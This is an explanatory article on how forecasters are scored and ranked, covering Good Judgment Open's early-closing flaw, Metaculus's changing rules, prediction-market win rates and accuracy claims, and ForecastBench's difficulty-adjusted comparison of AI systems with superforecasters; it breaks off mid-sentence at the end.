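Schuler and colleagues tested the scores on data from the Good Judgment Project's four seasons, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. The plain Brier score was only moderately related to the scores that account for timing (regression coefficients between 0.63 and 0.69), while those scores agreed closely with each other (0.94 to 1.00). How an organiser treats missing days therefore seems to matter much more than the exact weights.

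Earlier research had produced the well-known findings that ordinary volunteers forecast more accurately after a short online course in probability, and when they work in teams. The study found small benefits from each under the plain Brier score, but none under any score that accounts for timing. The authors suggest that training and team discussions take time, so people start forecasting later. If so, training and teamwork may still improve the forecasts people make, but the plain score exaggerated the benefit by ignoring days without a forecast.

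The advantage of superforecaster teams was larger under the linear time-weighted score, with a coefficient of −0.85, than under the plain score, with −0.56. The authors take this as evidence that the time-weighted score identifies skill better. Another explanation is that superforecasters are keen and log in early, in which case the score partly measures how much time people give to the tournament.

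Their simulations leave the same doubt. They created 200 artificial forecasters of known ability at a time, and found that scores that account for timing tracked ability better than the plain Brier score did. But they had assumed that more able forecasters tend to delay less. When they removed the assumed links between ability and habits such as delay, the time-weighted score lost its advantage. It is a good measure of ability if good forecasters start early because they can see further ahead, but a poorer one if they just have fewer other commitments.

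An organiser could also choose not to score every day's forecast. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) models an employer who wants to hire only good forecasters. The candidate privately learns more about an event as it approaches, and may misreport what they know to look better. The best hiring rule without randomisation judges the candidate on a single, well-timed prediction.

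### A reward for exaggerating

All of this assumes that people report their true beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and the other Cultivate sites was improper because of how it handled questions that closed early.

Many questions, such as whether a leader will leave office within a year, close as soon as the event happens. The sites calculated coverage from the days a question was open. If a question closed after two weeks, someone who had forecast throughout had 100% coverage, and those two weeks counted as much as a full year would have.

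In the proof, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week. Otherwise it never happens, and the question runs for 52 weeks. A forecaster says q for the first two weeks and, if the event hasn't happened, 0% for the other fifty. If the event happens, the score is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, the first two weeks are only 2/52 of the total, and the score is (2/52)q². The expected score is therefore

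0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q².

The expected score is lowest when q is about 74%, even though the forecaster believes 10%. Reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.081, while reporting 74% gives 0.026. Subtracting the crowd's score does not remove this incentive, because the forecaster can't affect the crowd's score.

The incentive grows as the early period gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance afterwards, the forecast with the best expected score for that day is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but that does not follow from their formula.) They also found a question, on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand, where the crowd's early forecasts were too high in roughly the way the scoring rule rewards. This is weak evidence, because it is only one question and people may simply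 overestimate the chance of dramatic news.

The fix is to calculate coverage from the question's scheduled length. If a 52-week question closes after two weeks, its score is multiplied by 2/52, and the best forecast in the example goes back to 10%. However, a forecaster who correctly predicts an early event then gets very little credit for it, which new users find confusing. The time-weighted Brier score needs the same fix if its weights stop when a question closes early. Without it, weights that rise each week would make 98% the best opening forecast in the example, because the first two weeks count for even less of a full year.

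When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company said it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the original tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. The uncorrected flaw casts some doubt on "extremizing", one of the project's techniques, which pushes the crowd's forecast towards 0% or 100%. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, the flawed rule gives a better expected score for saying 75% than for an honest 60%. They guess that the effect on the published results was small, and think the project would have won anyway, because its lead over the other teams was much larger than any advantage it could have gained from the flaw.

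Good Judgment also said that the private platform used by its superforecasters had a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public site has since adopted one. The RAND programme changed a related rule before it closed. In 2022, when it was called INFER, people could not withdraw from a question, so an abandoned forecast kept counting. By 2024 they could quit and receive no scores for later days. This lets forecasters choose when to stop as well as when to start, though they can't lock in a good score by quitting, because their scores for the earlier days still depend on the outcome.

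## Metaculus: ten years of changing the rules

Metaculus is a public site where volunteers forecast events in science, politics and technology. Like Good Judgment Open, it lets people choose their questions and shows them a crowd forecast, but it uses log scores, where higher is better. Its staff have changed the scoring and ranking rules several times since 2016. They have published many of their reasons and some of the rankings they tried and rejected.

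Metaculus announced its first big rule change in October 2016. It would average each person's score over a question's lifetime, so that people could no longer do well by "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It acknowledged that last-minute forecasts would now have very little effect on a score, and considered giving the final forecast some extra weight.

### Points for taking part

Until November 2023, Metaculus's main ranking used each forecaster's total "Metaculus points". The points for each question had a fixed part, which compared the forecast with an impartial baseline, and a relative part. Metaculus calculated the relative part as if the forecaster had bet against each of the other forecasters, at that person's odds.

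Suppose one person says 20%, another says 80%, and a newcomer says 50%. The newcomer thinks the event is more likely than the first person does, so they bet on it at the first person's odds. They also bet against it at the second person's odds. Each bet risks 0.2 to win 0.8. Whatever happens, the newcomer wins one bet and loses the other, for a total gain of 0.6. Metaculus used slightly different stakes, but the result is similar. The gain comes from the disagreement between the other two, so the newcomer doesn't need to know anything about the subject.

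The site also multiplied the relative part by log(1 + n/20), where n is the number of forecasters. That part therefore counted about 3.5 times as much on a question with 200 forecasters as on one with 20.

In February 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a weekly review of the coronavirus pandemic, joined Metaculus to forecast whether US regulators would authorise Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The crowd put the chance at 90%, which Mowshowitz thought was far too low. After looking at the points on offer for another question, he decided to leave, complaining in *Covid 2/11: As Expected* (2021) that "the points don't matter". Another blogger, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, explained the objection in more detail.

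*Mantic Monday* (2021), a column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the dispute. Both sides agreed that the scoring rule was proper, but the critics objected that it gave people bad incentives about which questions to answer and how hard to work on them. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could earn more points than someone who spent an hour on a single question, whereas on a betting market such as PredictIt the careless person would lose money.

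Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). According to *Mantic Monday*, Aguirre argued that the site became more useful as people made more predictions, so it made sense to give them a few points for taking part. Careful forecasts still earned many more points than careless ones. People who only wanted easy points would do best by copying the existing forecast, which would leave that forecast unchanged.

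The last point holds only until news makes the copied forecasts out of date, though Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight in the crowd forecast. Aguirre's argument is a good defence of the points as a reward for contributing, but not as a measure of skill. *Mantic Monday* found the reply somewhat reassuring, but suspected that ranking people accurately was not a high priority for Metaculus.

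### Baseline and Peer scores

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced the points with two separate scores and a ranking for each. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question, it is

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened).

A forecast of 50% always scores 0. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Baseline ranking adds up these scores, so it still rewards people who answer many questions.

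The score also rewards choosing easy questions. A forecaster who knows the true probability expects +71 points on an event with a 5% chance, but only +3 on one with a 40% chance. Both questions raise their expected total, so they have no reason to avoid the harder one if they have unlimited time. But if they have time for only one, they can expect about 25 times as many points from the easier question.

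Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as the average difference between a person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92. The first person beats the other two by 0.29 and 0.69, which average 0.49, for a Peer score of +49. The second gets +6 and the third −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

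The site's earlier Relative score compared each forecaster with the median of the others' forecasts, which is hard to beat. Most people had negative scores, and many found this demoralising. The idea for the Peer score came from Nuño Sempere, who had criticised the incentives on several forecasting platforms.

Subtracting other people's scores removes the unavoidable part of a question's difficulty, as it does on Good Judgment Open. Using log scores also affects which questions are worth answering. With Brier scores, correcting the crowd's 3% on the Three Gorges Dam question earned far less than correcting a forecast from 50% to 60%. With Peer scores, if everyone else forecasts 3% and the true probability is 0.1% (the lowest forecast Metaculus allows), someone who forecasts 0.1% expects to score +2.6, compared with +2.0 for correctly moving from 50% to 60%. Metaculus gives this sensitivity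 to very likely and very unlikely events as its main reason for using log scores.

A Peer score still depends on who else answers the question. Scoring +20 is easier against beginners than against experts, so a forecaster could raise their score by looking for weak opponents. Metaculus has removed one incentive to do this by awarding no medals for its three beginner tournaments, which it had discouraged experienced forecasters from entering.

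### Who came top in the trials

Metaculus wanted a second ranking for people who work hard on a few questions. According to *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), the staff first ranked users by average Peer score, but the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky.

The staff then tried a minimum of 30 questions. This time, everyone at the top had answered between 30 and 40. When the staff raised or lowered the minimum, the top places went to people who had answered just over the new minimum. The staff also disliked excluding people who had missed the minimum by one question.

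Luck explains these records better than the idea that people stopped forecasting once they had a good average. An average over 30 questions varies by chance about three times as much as an average over 300, so the highest and lowest averages tend to belong to people with short records. These people had also presumably built up their records before the ranking existed, so they could not have been trying to climb it.

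Metaculus solved this by adding virtual questions with a score of zero to the record of anyone who had answered fewer than 40, enough to bring their total to 40. A person with an average of +60 on four questions would therefore get 240 ÷ 40 = +6, while a person with an average of +20 on 40 questions would keep their +20. Someone with 39 questions would lose only a fortieth of their average. A few lucky guesses are no longer enough to top the rankings, though luck still matters more at 40 questions than at 400.

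The zeros also reduce the incentive to be selective. Until a forecaster has answered 40 questions, the site divides their total score by 40, so every question with a positive expected Peer score should improve their position. After that, a new question helps only if they expect to score above their current average on it.

### Joining a question late

The first version of this ranking discouraged people from joining questions late. The Peer score counts the days before a person's first forecast as zero, but the ranking still gave the question full weight in that person's average.

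Suppose a forecaster has an average Peer score of +20 on 40 questions, each of which they forecast from start to finish. They join another question halfway through and beat the other forecasters by 20 points for the rest of it. Their Peer score on that question is +10, because the first half counts as zero. Their average falls to 810 ÷ 41, or about 19.8, even though they forecast as well as usual.

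Since 2024 the site has used a different formula, given in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*:

Peer Accuracy = total Peer score ÷ total coverage.

If total coverage is below 30, the site divides by 30, which has the same effect as the virtual zeros. In the example, the extra question adds 0.5 to the forecaster's coverage, and their score stays at 20 (810 ÷ 40.5).

The table shows how this forecaster's average would change with different choices on the extra question. "Edge" means the amount by which they beat the others while their forecast is in place.

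| Choice on the extra question | Average before 2024 | Average since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip it | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Join halfway, with an edge of +20 | 19.76 | 20.00 |
| Join at the start, with an edge of +5 in the first half and +20 in the second | 19.82 | 19.82 |
| Join at the start, with an edge of +5 throughout | 19.63 | 19.63 |

The new formula is fairer to someone who finds a question late, but it can also reward waiting. If a forecaster expects an edge of +5 in the first half of a question and +20 in the second, the old formula made it better to join at the start than halfway through (19.82 against 19.76). Under the new formula, they should wait, because waiting keeps their average at 20. Someone with a larger edge in the first half should join early under either formula.

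The last row shows a problem that the change did not address. As with other averages of relative scores, a forecaster who averages +20 lowers their expected average by answering a question on which they expect only +5, even though their forecast would probably improve the crowd's.

Metaculus acknowledges that users who care only about this ranking may avoid some questions. One of its ideas is to let people choose, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question will count towards their average. Someone with an edge of +5 could then help the crowd without lowering their average. The choice would be final, so nobody could remove a question after a bad result.

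However, this would make it easier to get a high average by choosing questions. People would count only the questions they expected to do best on, so their averages would be a poorer guide to how well they would forecast on questions someone else chose. The site could publish the share of questions each person counted, which would at least show how selective they had been. Metaculus's medal rules in mid-2026 did not include the option.

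### Hiding the crowd forecast

The crowd forecast is more accurate than most of the people who contribute to it, so copying it usually earns a positive Peer score. To make this harder, Metaculus hides the crowd forecast when a question opens, usually for two or three days but sometimes for weeks in tournaments.

A short hidden period does little to stop people from copying the crowd forecast. If the site hides the forecast for the first three days of a 100-day question, someone who copies it from the fourth day onwards still gets credit for 97% of the question's lifetime. Metaculus therefore gave the hidden period extra weight in some tournaments. If it counted for half of a question's coverage, anyone who waited for the crowd forecast could get at most 50% coverage. The prize formula used until March 2024 multiplied by coverage, so a forecaster who waited on every question would have lost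 at least half of their prize.

Metaculus hides the crowd forecast only temporarily. Hiding it throughout would prevent all copying, but Metaculus also wants to give the public and its partners accurate forecasts while they are still useful.

Another solution is to score only the forecasts in place at a set time. Metaculus now has "spot" scores, which usually use the time when the crowd forecast becomes visible. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, run with Astral Codex Ten, ranked people on the forecasts they had in place on 17 January and offered $10,000 in prizes. People could keep updating their forecasts, but later changes did not affect the contest. This removes the gain from waiting for news after the deadline, and people who are too busy to keep checking the site don't lose points. But it also gives forecasters no reason within the contest to keep their forecasts up to date,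 which is why Metaculus normally scores the whole period.

### Questions that end early

If a question closes early because the event has happened, Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for the rest of the question's scheduled lifetime. This rule, which Metaculus calls "score truncation", prevents the exaggeration that Sempere and Lawsen found on Good Judgment Open. For example, if a forecaster has a score of +60 when the event happens, a tenth of the way through the question's scheduled lifetime, they receive +6.

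Early closings can also distort a ranking of forecasters, even if the score for each question is proper. Metaculus gives the example of ten questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving as "yes" this week, and will otherwise resolve as "no" after five years. An optimist predicts 99% on all ten. After a week, about five have resolved, all as "yes", and the optimist looks almost perfect, with an average log score of −0.01. After five years, the optimist's average over all ten is about −2.3, much worse than the −0.69 of someone who predicted 50%.

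To prevent this, Metaculus assigns each question to a ranking period based on its scheduled dates, and keeps it there even if it closes early. The optimist therefore can't use the five early successes to win a medal in the one-year ranking. They count in the five-year ranking, where the five failures will eventually count too.

### Tournament prizes

Tournaments use the sum of Peer scores instead of the average, and skipped questions score zero, so a score of +5 on a question always raises a forecaster's total. Newcomers can also join late without starting in last place. In its summer 2026 tournament for AI forecasting programs, Metaculus told developers that late entrants would start with 0 points, in the middle of the leaderboard.

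Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. If one forecaster has 200 points and another has 100, the first gets four times as much money. Metaculus says squaring encourages people to forecast every question and to start early. Another 20 points add 8,400 to the squared total of someone who already has 200, but only 400 to that of someone who has none.

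Squaring also creates a reason to gamble, because a large gain adds more to the squared total than an equally large loss removes. Suppose a forecaster reaches the last question with 500 points and believes the event has a 60% chance, while everyone else says 50%. They maximize their expected squared total by saying about 62%, but this raises it by less than 0.1% compared with an honest 60%. A forecaster with only 100 points has a much stronger incentive to exaggerate. Saying 60% gives them an expected squared total of about 10,800, while saying 99.9% gives about 17,200, because a very bad score can't reduce their prize below zero.

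Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The calculation supports this for people who can expect a high total. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the top five in the summer Metaculus Cup had between 533 and 661 points on 20 August 2026. People with totals near zero still have a reason to exaggerate towards the end, though many of them would win little or nothing either way, and Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50.

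The rules for Peer Accuracy and tournament prizes were still in force in August 2026, and Metaculus does not seem to have announced any changes between then and early December. The autumn Metaculus Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027, has a prize pool of $5,000.

Adding up scores favours forecasters with time to answer every question, and AI programs have plenty. De Neufville reports that they held five of the top ten places in the summer cup. Some of their lead may come from answering more questions, and answering them sooner, rather than from better judgment. Ranking by total Peer score divided by coverage would help separate the two, but it would also bring back the incentive to skip questions. Under its general competition rules, Metaculus doesn't pay prizes to AI programs unless a tournament allows it, but people may use AI to help with their own forecasts.

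## Prediction markets: win rates, profits and the platforms' own accuracy figures

Good Judgment Open and Metaculus adjust for a question's difficulty by subtracting other people's scores. In a prediction market, the price makes the adjustment. On Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, or contracts on the opposite outcome. If the true probability is p and the price in dollars is c, then on each contract

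expected profit = p − c.

Easy questions give the buyer no advantage, because a contract on a near-certain event costs nearly the $1 it would pay. Copying the market's forecast earns nothing either. According to *The copier line*, copying can still get a good Brier score, including in ForecastBench, an AI test whose prompts contain market prices.

### Why a high win rate can lose money

A trader's win rate is the share of their bets that paid off, regardless of price. Suppose someone buys 100 contracts at 99 cents each, on independent events that each have a 98% chance of happening. They can expect to gain one cent on each of 98 contracts and lose 99 cents on each of the other two. Their expected win rate is 98%, and their expected loss is $1.98 − $0.98 = $1. Kalshi's fee makes the loss slightly larger. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gives the fee for accepting someone else's offer as 7%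 × price × (1 − price), which at 99 cents is about 7% of the one-cent gain.

A short record can hide the problem. A trader has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of winning all 100 bets and making a $1 profit, and another 27% chance of losing exactly one and breaking even. So about 40% of people who followed this losing strategy would not have lost money after 100 bets. Traders can also start again under another name. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several Polymarket accounts, or "wallets". Someone who made 100 separate bets from each of ten wallets would have a 76% chance of at least one perfect record.

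Contracts priced as near-certain sometimes lose. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, reports that on the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning, but David Crowley won. Anyone who had paid 95 cents for a contract on Hong needed 19 successful bets at that price to make up for the loss.

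*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that high-priced contracts on Polymarket have tended to be slightly too cheap and long shots too expensive, the reverse of the error in the example. But a trader's win rate doesn't show whether they benefited, because winning 98% of the time makes money on contracts bought at 97 cents and loses money on contracts bought at 99. The table shows what three traders can expect from 100 contracts each.

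| Price paid | True probability | Expected win rate | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | 98% | 98% | −$1 |
| 50 cents | 55% | 55% | +$5 |
| 10 cents | 15% | 15% | +$5 |

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found real cases like the one in the last row. When AI models disagreed with the market by 50 percentage points or more, they lost most of their bets, but their rare wins paid so much that they could still make a profit.

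A more useful measure compares the win rate with the rate that the prices implied. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) does this for 367,615 positions in Kalshi's election markets. People who made only one trade paid prices that implied a 43.8% win rate, but won 27.5% of the time. Among people with more than 100 trades, those who bet mostly on one side won 59.6% of the time, against an implied 51.0%. They had mostly backed the winning side in a single election, and according to the study, their result could have been luck rather than skill.

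### What the leaderboards show

Polymarket ranks traders by profit or trading volume, not by win rate, according to its developer guide, *Get trader leaderboard rankings*. The rankings can cover a day, a week, a month or all time, and can be limited to subjects such as politics, sports or weather. The default is profit over one day, which is far too short to distinguish skill from luck. Volume is no better as a measure of skill, and traders can inflate it by rapidly buying and selling the same contract. *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) reports research showing that such trading had significantly increased Polymarket's volume.

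Kalshi ranks only traders who opt in, according to its *Leaderboard* help page. Traders who are doing well have more reason to opt in, so someone halfway down the list may be well above average for the whole site. SASWAVE's *Kalshi Leaderboard Scraper*, a tool for copying the rankings, lists volume, profit and "Predictions accuracy", but Kalshi's help page doesn't explain how it measures any of them. Manifold, where people trade with play money, has also ranked traders by profit.

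Win rates matter more on outside services that help people copy successful traders. According to *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026), these services typically select wallets by past win rate, total profit and activity, measures that cannot reliably separate skill from luck.

Traders can raise a win rate that counts only closed positions by leaving their losing positions open. Frank (2026), in *In-depth analysis of 27,000 trades by Polymarket's top ten whales*, an article from the cryptocurrency trade press, found this among the ten accounts with the largest profits in December 2025. The top account, SeriouslySirius, had won 73.7% of its 4,690 closed positions, or about 3,457, but it also had 1,791 unclosed losing positions. Counting those lowers its win rate to 53.3% (3,457 of 6,481). The second account's win rate fell from 83.5% to 50.9%. Neither trader necessarily meant to mislead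 anyone, since a losing contract is worth nothing and leaving it open saves time and fees.

Profit figures that leave out open positions can also be misleading. The ninth account had made about $1.76 million on closed positions but was losing $2.68 million on open ones, so overall it was down about $920,000.

Tests of AI traders have a similar problem. *Prediction Arena* (2026) counts only settled positions, and reports a 71.4% win rate for a version of Grok that made 18 trades on Polymarket. With so few trades, 71.4% must mean five wins out of seven or ten out of fourteen. Someone betting at random on even-odds events would do at least that well 23% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. The paper calls the model's approach "highly selective, precision-oriented", but so few results are weak evidence for that description.

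Buying contracts that are almost certain to pay would raise a win rate too, but there is less evidence that successful traders rely on this. Jia and Sun studied wallets selected for, among other things, a profit and a win rate of at least 65% over 180 days. During one week in October 2026, only 11.2% of these wallets' purchases cost 90 cents or more, while 11.6% cost less than 10 cents. These are percentages of the number of purchases, not of the money spent, so the wallets could still have made a few very large bets on near-certain events.

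### What profit fails to measure

Profit takes account of difficulty, but it also depends on the size of the stake. A trader who buys 100,000 contracts at 50 cents on events with a 51% chance can expect to make $1,000. A trader who buys 100 contracts at the same price on events with a 60% chance can expect to make only $10. A profit ranking would put the first trader far ahead, although the second beat the market's forecast by 10 percentage points and the first by only 1.

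Traders can also make money without forecasting anything. In one basketball game, SeriouslySirius bought contracts on both teams for a combined price of about 96 cents, and one of the two was certain to pay $1. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. Speed also helps, since a program that reads the news first can buy before the price moves. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that automated traders made up 5% of wallets but 75% of volume.

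Luck is harder to rule out when a trader bets on related events, because those bets win or lose together. Someone who backs the same party in 50 races has made something closer to one bet than 50. In Jia and Sun's simulations, when a test treated related bets as independent, 12.5% to 39.4% of the accounts it identified as skilled were false positives. A stricter test that allowed for the connections between bets reduced this to between 0.4% and 0.6%.

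*Whether Is Not When* (2026) splits Polymarket profits into those from predicting whether an event would happen and those from predicting when. Of 13,241 accounts, 7.8% made timing profits large enough to pass a standard 5% significance test, though about 5% would pass by luck alone. The study estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% had real skill at timing, and that almost none had skill at predicting whether events would happen. Some of the timing skill seems to last, since 22.5% of the accounts that passed on the earlier half of their questions also passed on the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others.

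Even lasting profits do not show that a trader would do well on questions someone else chose. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) explains that one test, which classed 54,477 accounts as skilled, measures profitability "conditional on the account's chosen opportunity set". A person who makes money by reading basketball injury reports quickly may be unable to forecast elections well.

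Some bettors may already know the answer. In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (2026) looked at bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Across the whole site, 14% of these bets won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence matters. In a follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the group looked for wallets that bet on few subjects and won more than 75% of their long shots. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that 152 of these wallets did especially well in military markets, with an average win rate of 97.2%.

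The collective selected the wallets partly for their success, which makes the 97.2% less striking, and it acknowledges that luck could explain some of the wallets' results. The 52% is stronger evidence because it covers every large long-shot bet in those markets. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners on Polymarket. Both findings could be right, because the 152 wallets made $8 million in total, an average of about $53,000 each.

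### The platforms' own accuracy figures

Polymarket's page *How accurate is Polymarket?* also gives figures for the platform's overall accuracy. Polymarket takes the price at several points before each market resolves and counts the market as correct at each point if the outcome with the highest price turned out to be right. A price of 51% therefore counts as much as a price of 99%. Copies of the page from February and August 2026 give these results.

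| Time before resolution | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| 12 hours | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| 1 day | 88.2% | 96.3% |
| 1 week | 88.8% | 94.1% |
| 1 month | 91.9% | 90.1% |

In August, the error rate was 9.9% for prices a month before resolution and 1.4% for prices four hours before. In the February copy, however, prices seemed more accurate a month ahead than a day ahead. Forecasts of the same events should generally improve with time, so the most likely explanation is that the rows cover different markets. For example, a market that opened a week before a football match has no one-month price. Polymarket would have to follow the same markets throughout to show how much accuracy improves as an event approaches.

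A platform's accuracy figure depends just as much on its mix of markets. Suppose ten candidates run for office and Polymarket lists a yes-or-no contract for each. If traders know nothing about the candidates and price "yes" at 10 cents in every contract, "no" leads in all ten and is right in nine, giving 90% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.09. Across Polymarket as a whole, 73.8% of markets resolved "no", so always predicting "no" would have been right that often.

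Adding near-certain markets has a similar effect. If 100 well-calibrated markets each have a favourite at 70%, their accuracy is 70% and their Brier score is 0.21. Adding 400 markets with a favourite at 99% raises the accuracy to 93% and improves the Brier score to 0.05, although the original forecasts are no better.

Alex McCullough, the data scientist whose work the February page credits, tried to limit this problem in an earlier analysis. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reported accuracy of 94% four hours ahead and 90% a month ahead. According to a repost of the article, McCullough had excluded markets priced above 90% or below 10% when the outcome was already known but Polymarket had not yet settled them. The August 2026 page doesn't mention any such exclusion. Its four-hour figure is higher, but the markets also changed over those 17 months,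 so we can't tell from the comparison how much the exclusion matters.

Kalshi's researchers published a study of 2.3 million bets in August 2026. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, gives a Brier score of 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. The three-month score is more useful to anyone making plans, but a forecaster with no knowledge would get the same score in the ten-candidate example.

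Differences in difficulty also distort comparisons between fields. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports Brier scores for Polymarket's largest markets of 0.0256 twelve hours before resolution and 0.0159 a day before. It compares the site's scores with those of sports betting odds, which range from 0.18 to 0.22. Sports leagues try to arrange close contests, so bookmakers would score worse than Polymarket even if they were equally good at forecasting.

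Calibration is harder to improve by adding easy markets. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports a study of about one million contracts and questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, which found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that a market could give every sports team a 50% chance of winning and be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. An overall result can also hide errors that differ by subject. For example, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices in political markets are often too close to 50%.

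The fairest test compares forecasts of the same events on the same days. Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, did this for 25 central bank meetings and found that Polymarket's average daily Brier score was about 18% worse than that of Good Judgment's superforecasters. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which already had a strong record on interest rates, so the choice of subject may have favoured the company.

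Whether prediction markets beat poll-based forecasts can also depend on the date of the comparison. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of the 2026 US midterm elections, which found that markets did better than poll-based forecasts only near election day, when the polls and forecasts had become out of date.

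## ForecastBench: comparing AI systems and people who answered different questions

Researchers can't always compare forecasts of the same events, because developers release new AI systems every few months, long after the human forecasters have answered their questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test that ranks AI systems alongside superforecasters. It tries to make the comparison fair by estimating how hard each question was.

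*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) originally compared people and AI systems on the same 200 questions. The superforecasters beat the best AI system by more than chance could plausibly explain (p < 0.001).

The institute now publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates by filling in templates with data from public databases. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would be more frequent than over the previous 360 days. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

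The superforecasters have answered only once, in July 2024. According to *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, 39 of them took part, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI systems have since answered thousands of other questions. In October 2025 the best AI system on the leaderboard was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had answered none of the questions the superforecasters did.

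### Subtracting each question's difficulty

ForecastBench first ranked forecasters by plain Brier score, where lower is better. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that this stopped working once forecasters answered different questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores on a sample of ForecastBench questions.

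The institute therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty of all questions.

A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose two forecasters each answer one question, neither event happens, and the average difficulty is 0.08.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
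|---|---|---|
| Market price | 5% | 40% |
| Forecast | 8% | 30% |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.006 | 0.090 |
| Market's Brier score (difficulty) | 0.003 | 0.160 |
| Adjusted score | 0.084 | 0.010 |

The forecaster with the easy question has a much better Brier score but did slightly worse than the market. The other forecaster beat the market, so gets the better adjusted score. Luck still matters on a single question. If the second event had happened, the market would have scored 0.36 and the forecaster 0.49, for an adjusted score of 0.21. Over many questions, the unavoidable part of the score, p(1 − p), cancels, as it does when Good Judgment Open subtracts the crowd's score.

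Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model. The model assumes that

Brier score = forecaster's term + question's term + random error.

The method uses the terms that best fit all the scores at once. Like the item response models that researchers applied to the Good Judgment Project, it depends on forecasters who answered some of the same questions as others. In this example, an older AI system provides that overlap.

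| | 2024 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | none |
| Older AI system | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Newer AI system | none | 0.15 |

The older system scored 0.04 worse in 2025, so by the model's estimate the 2025 questions were 0.04 harder. The newer system's 0.15 is then equivalent to 0.11 on the 2024 questions, only 0.01 worse than the superforecasters' score.

That conclusion holds only if the older system was equally good in both years. But an AI system's training data ends at a cutoff date, so its knowledge becomes stale. If half of the older system's decline came from stale knowledge, the 2025 questions were only 0.02 harder, and the newer system is really 0.03 behind. The institute limits this problem by leaving out models more than a year past their training cutoff when it estimates difficulty. A smaller decline within that year could still make new systems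 look better than they are.

### How well the adjusted score finds skill

The institute tested the adjusted score in a simulation, where it knew how good each forecaster was. *The copier line* gives the results from the institute's technical report as rank correlations, where 1 means that a score ranked all the forecasters correctly.

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
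| Metaculus's Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The Peer score may do worse because an equally skilled forecaster scores lower in later rounds if stronger AI systems have joined. A market price is a steadier reference, though markets can also become more accurate over time.

Real rankings take time to settle, so the institute waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard. After 50 days of results, about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

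Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the average adjusted score as a "Brier Index", on which higher is better:

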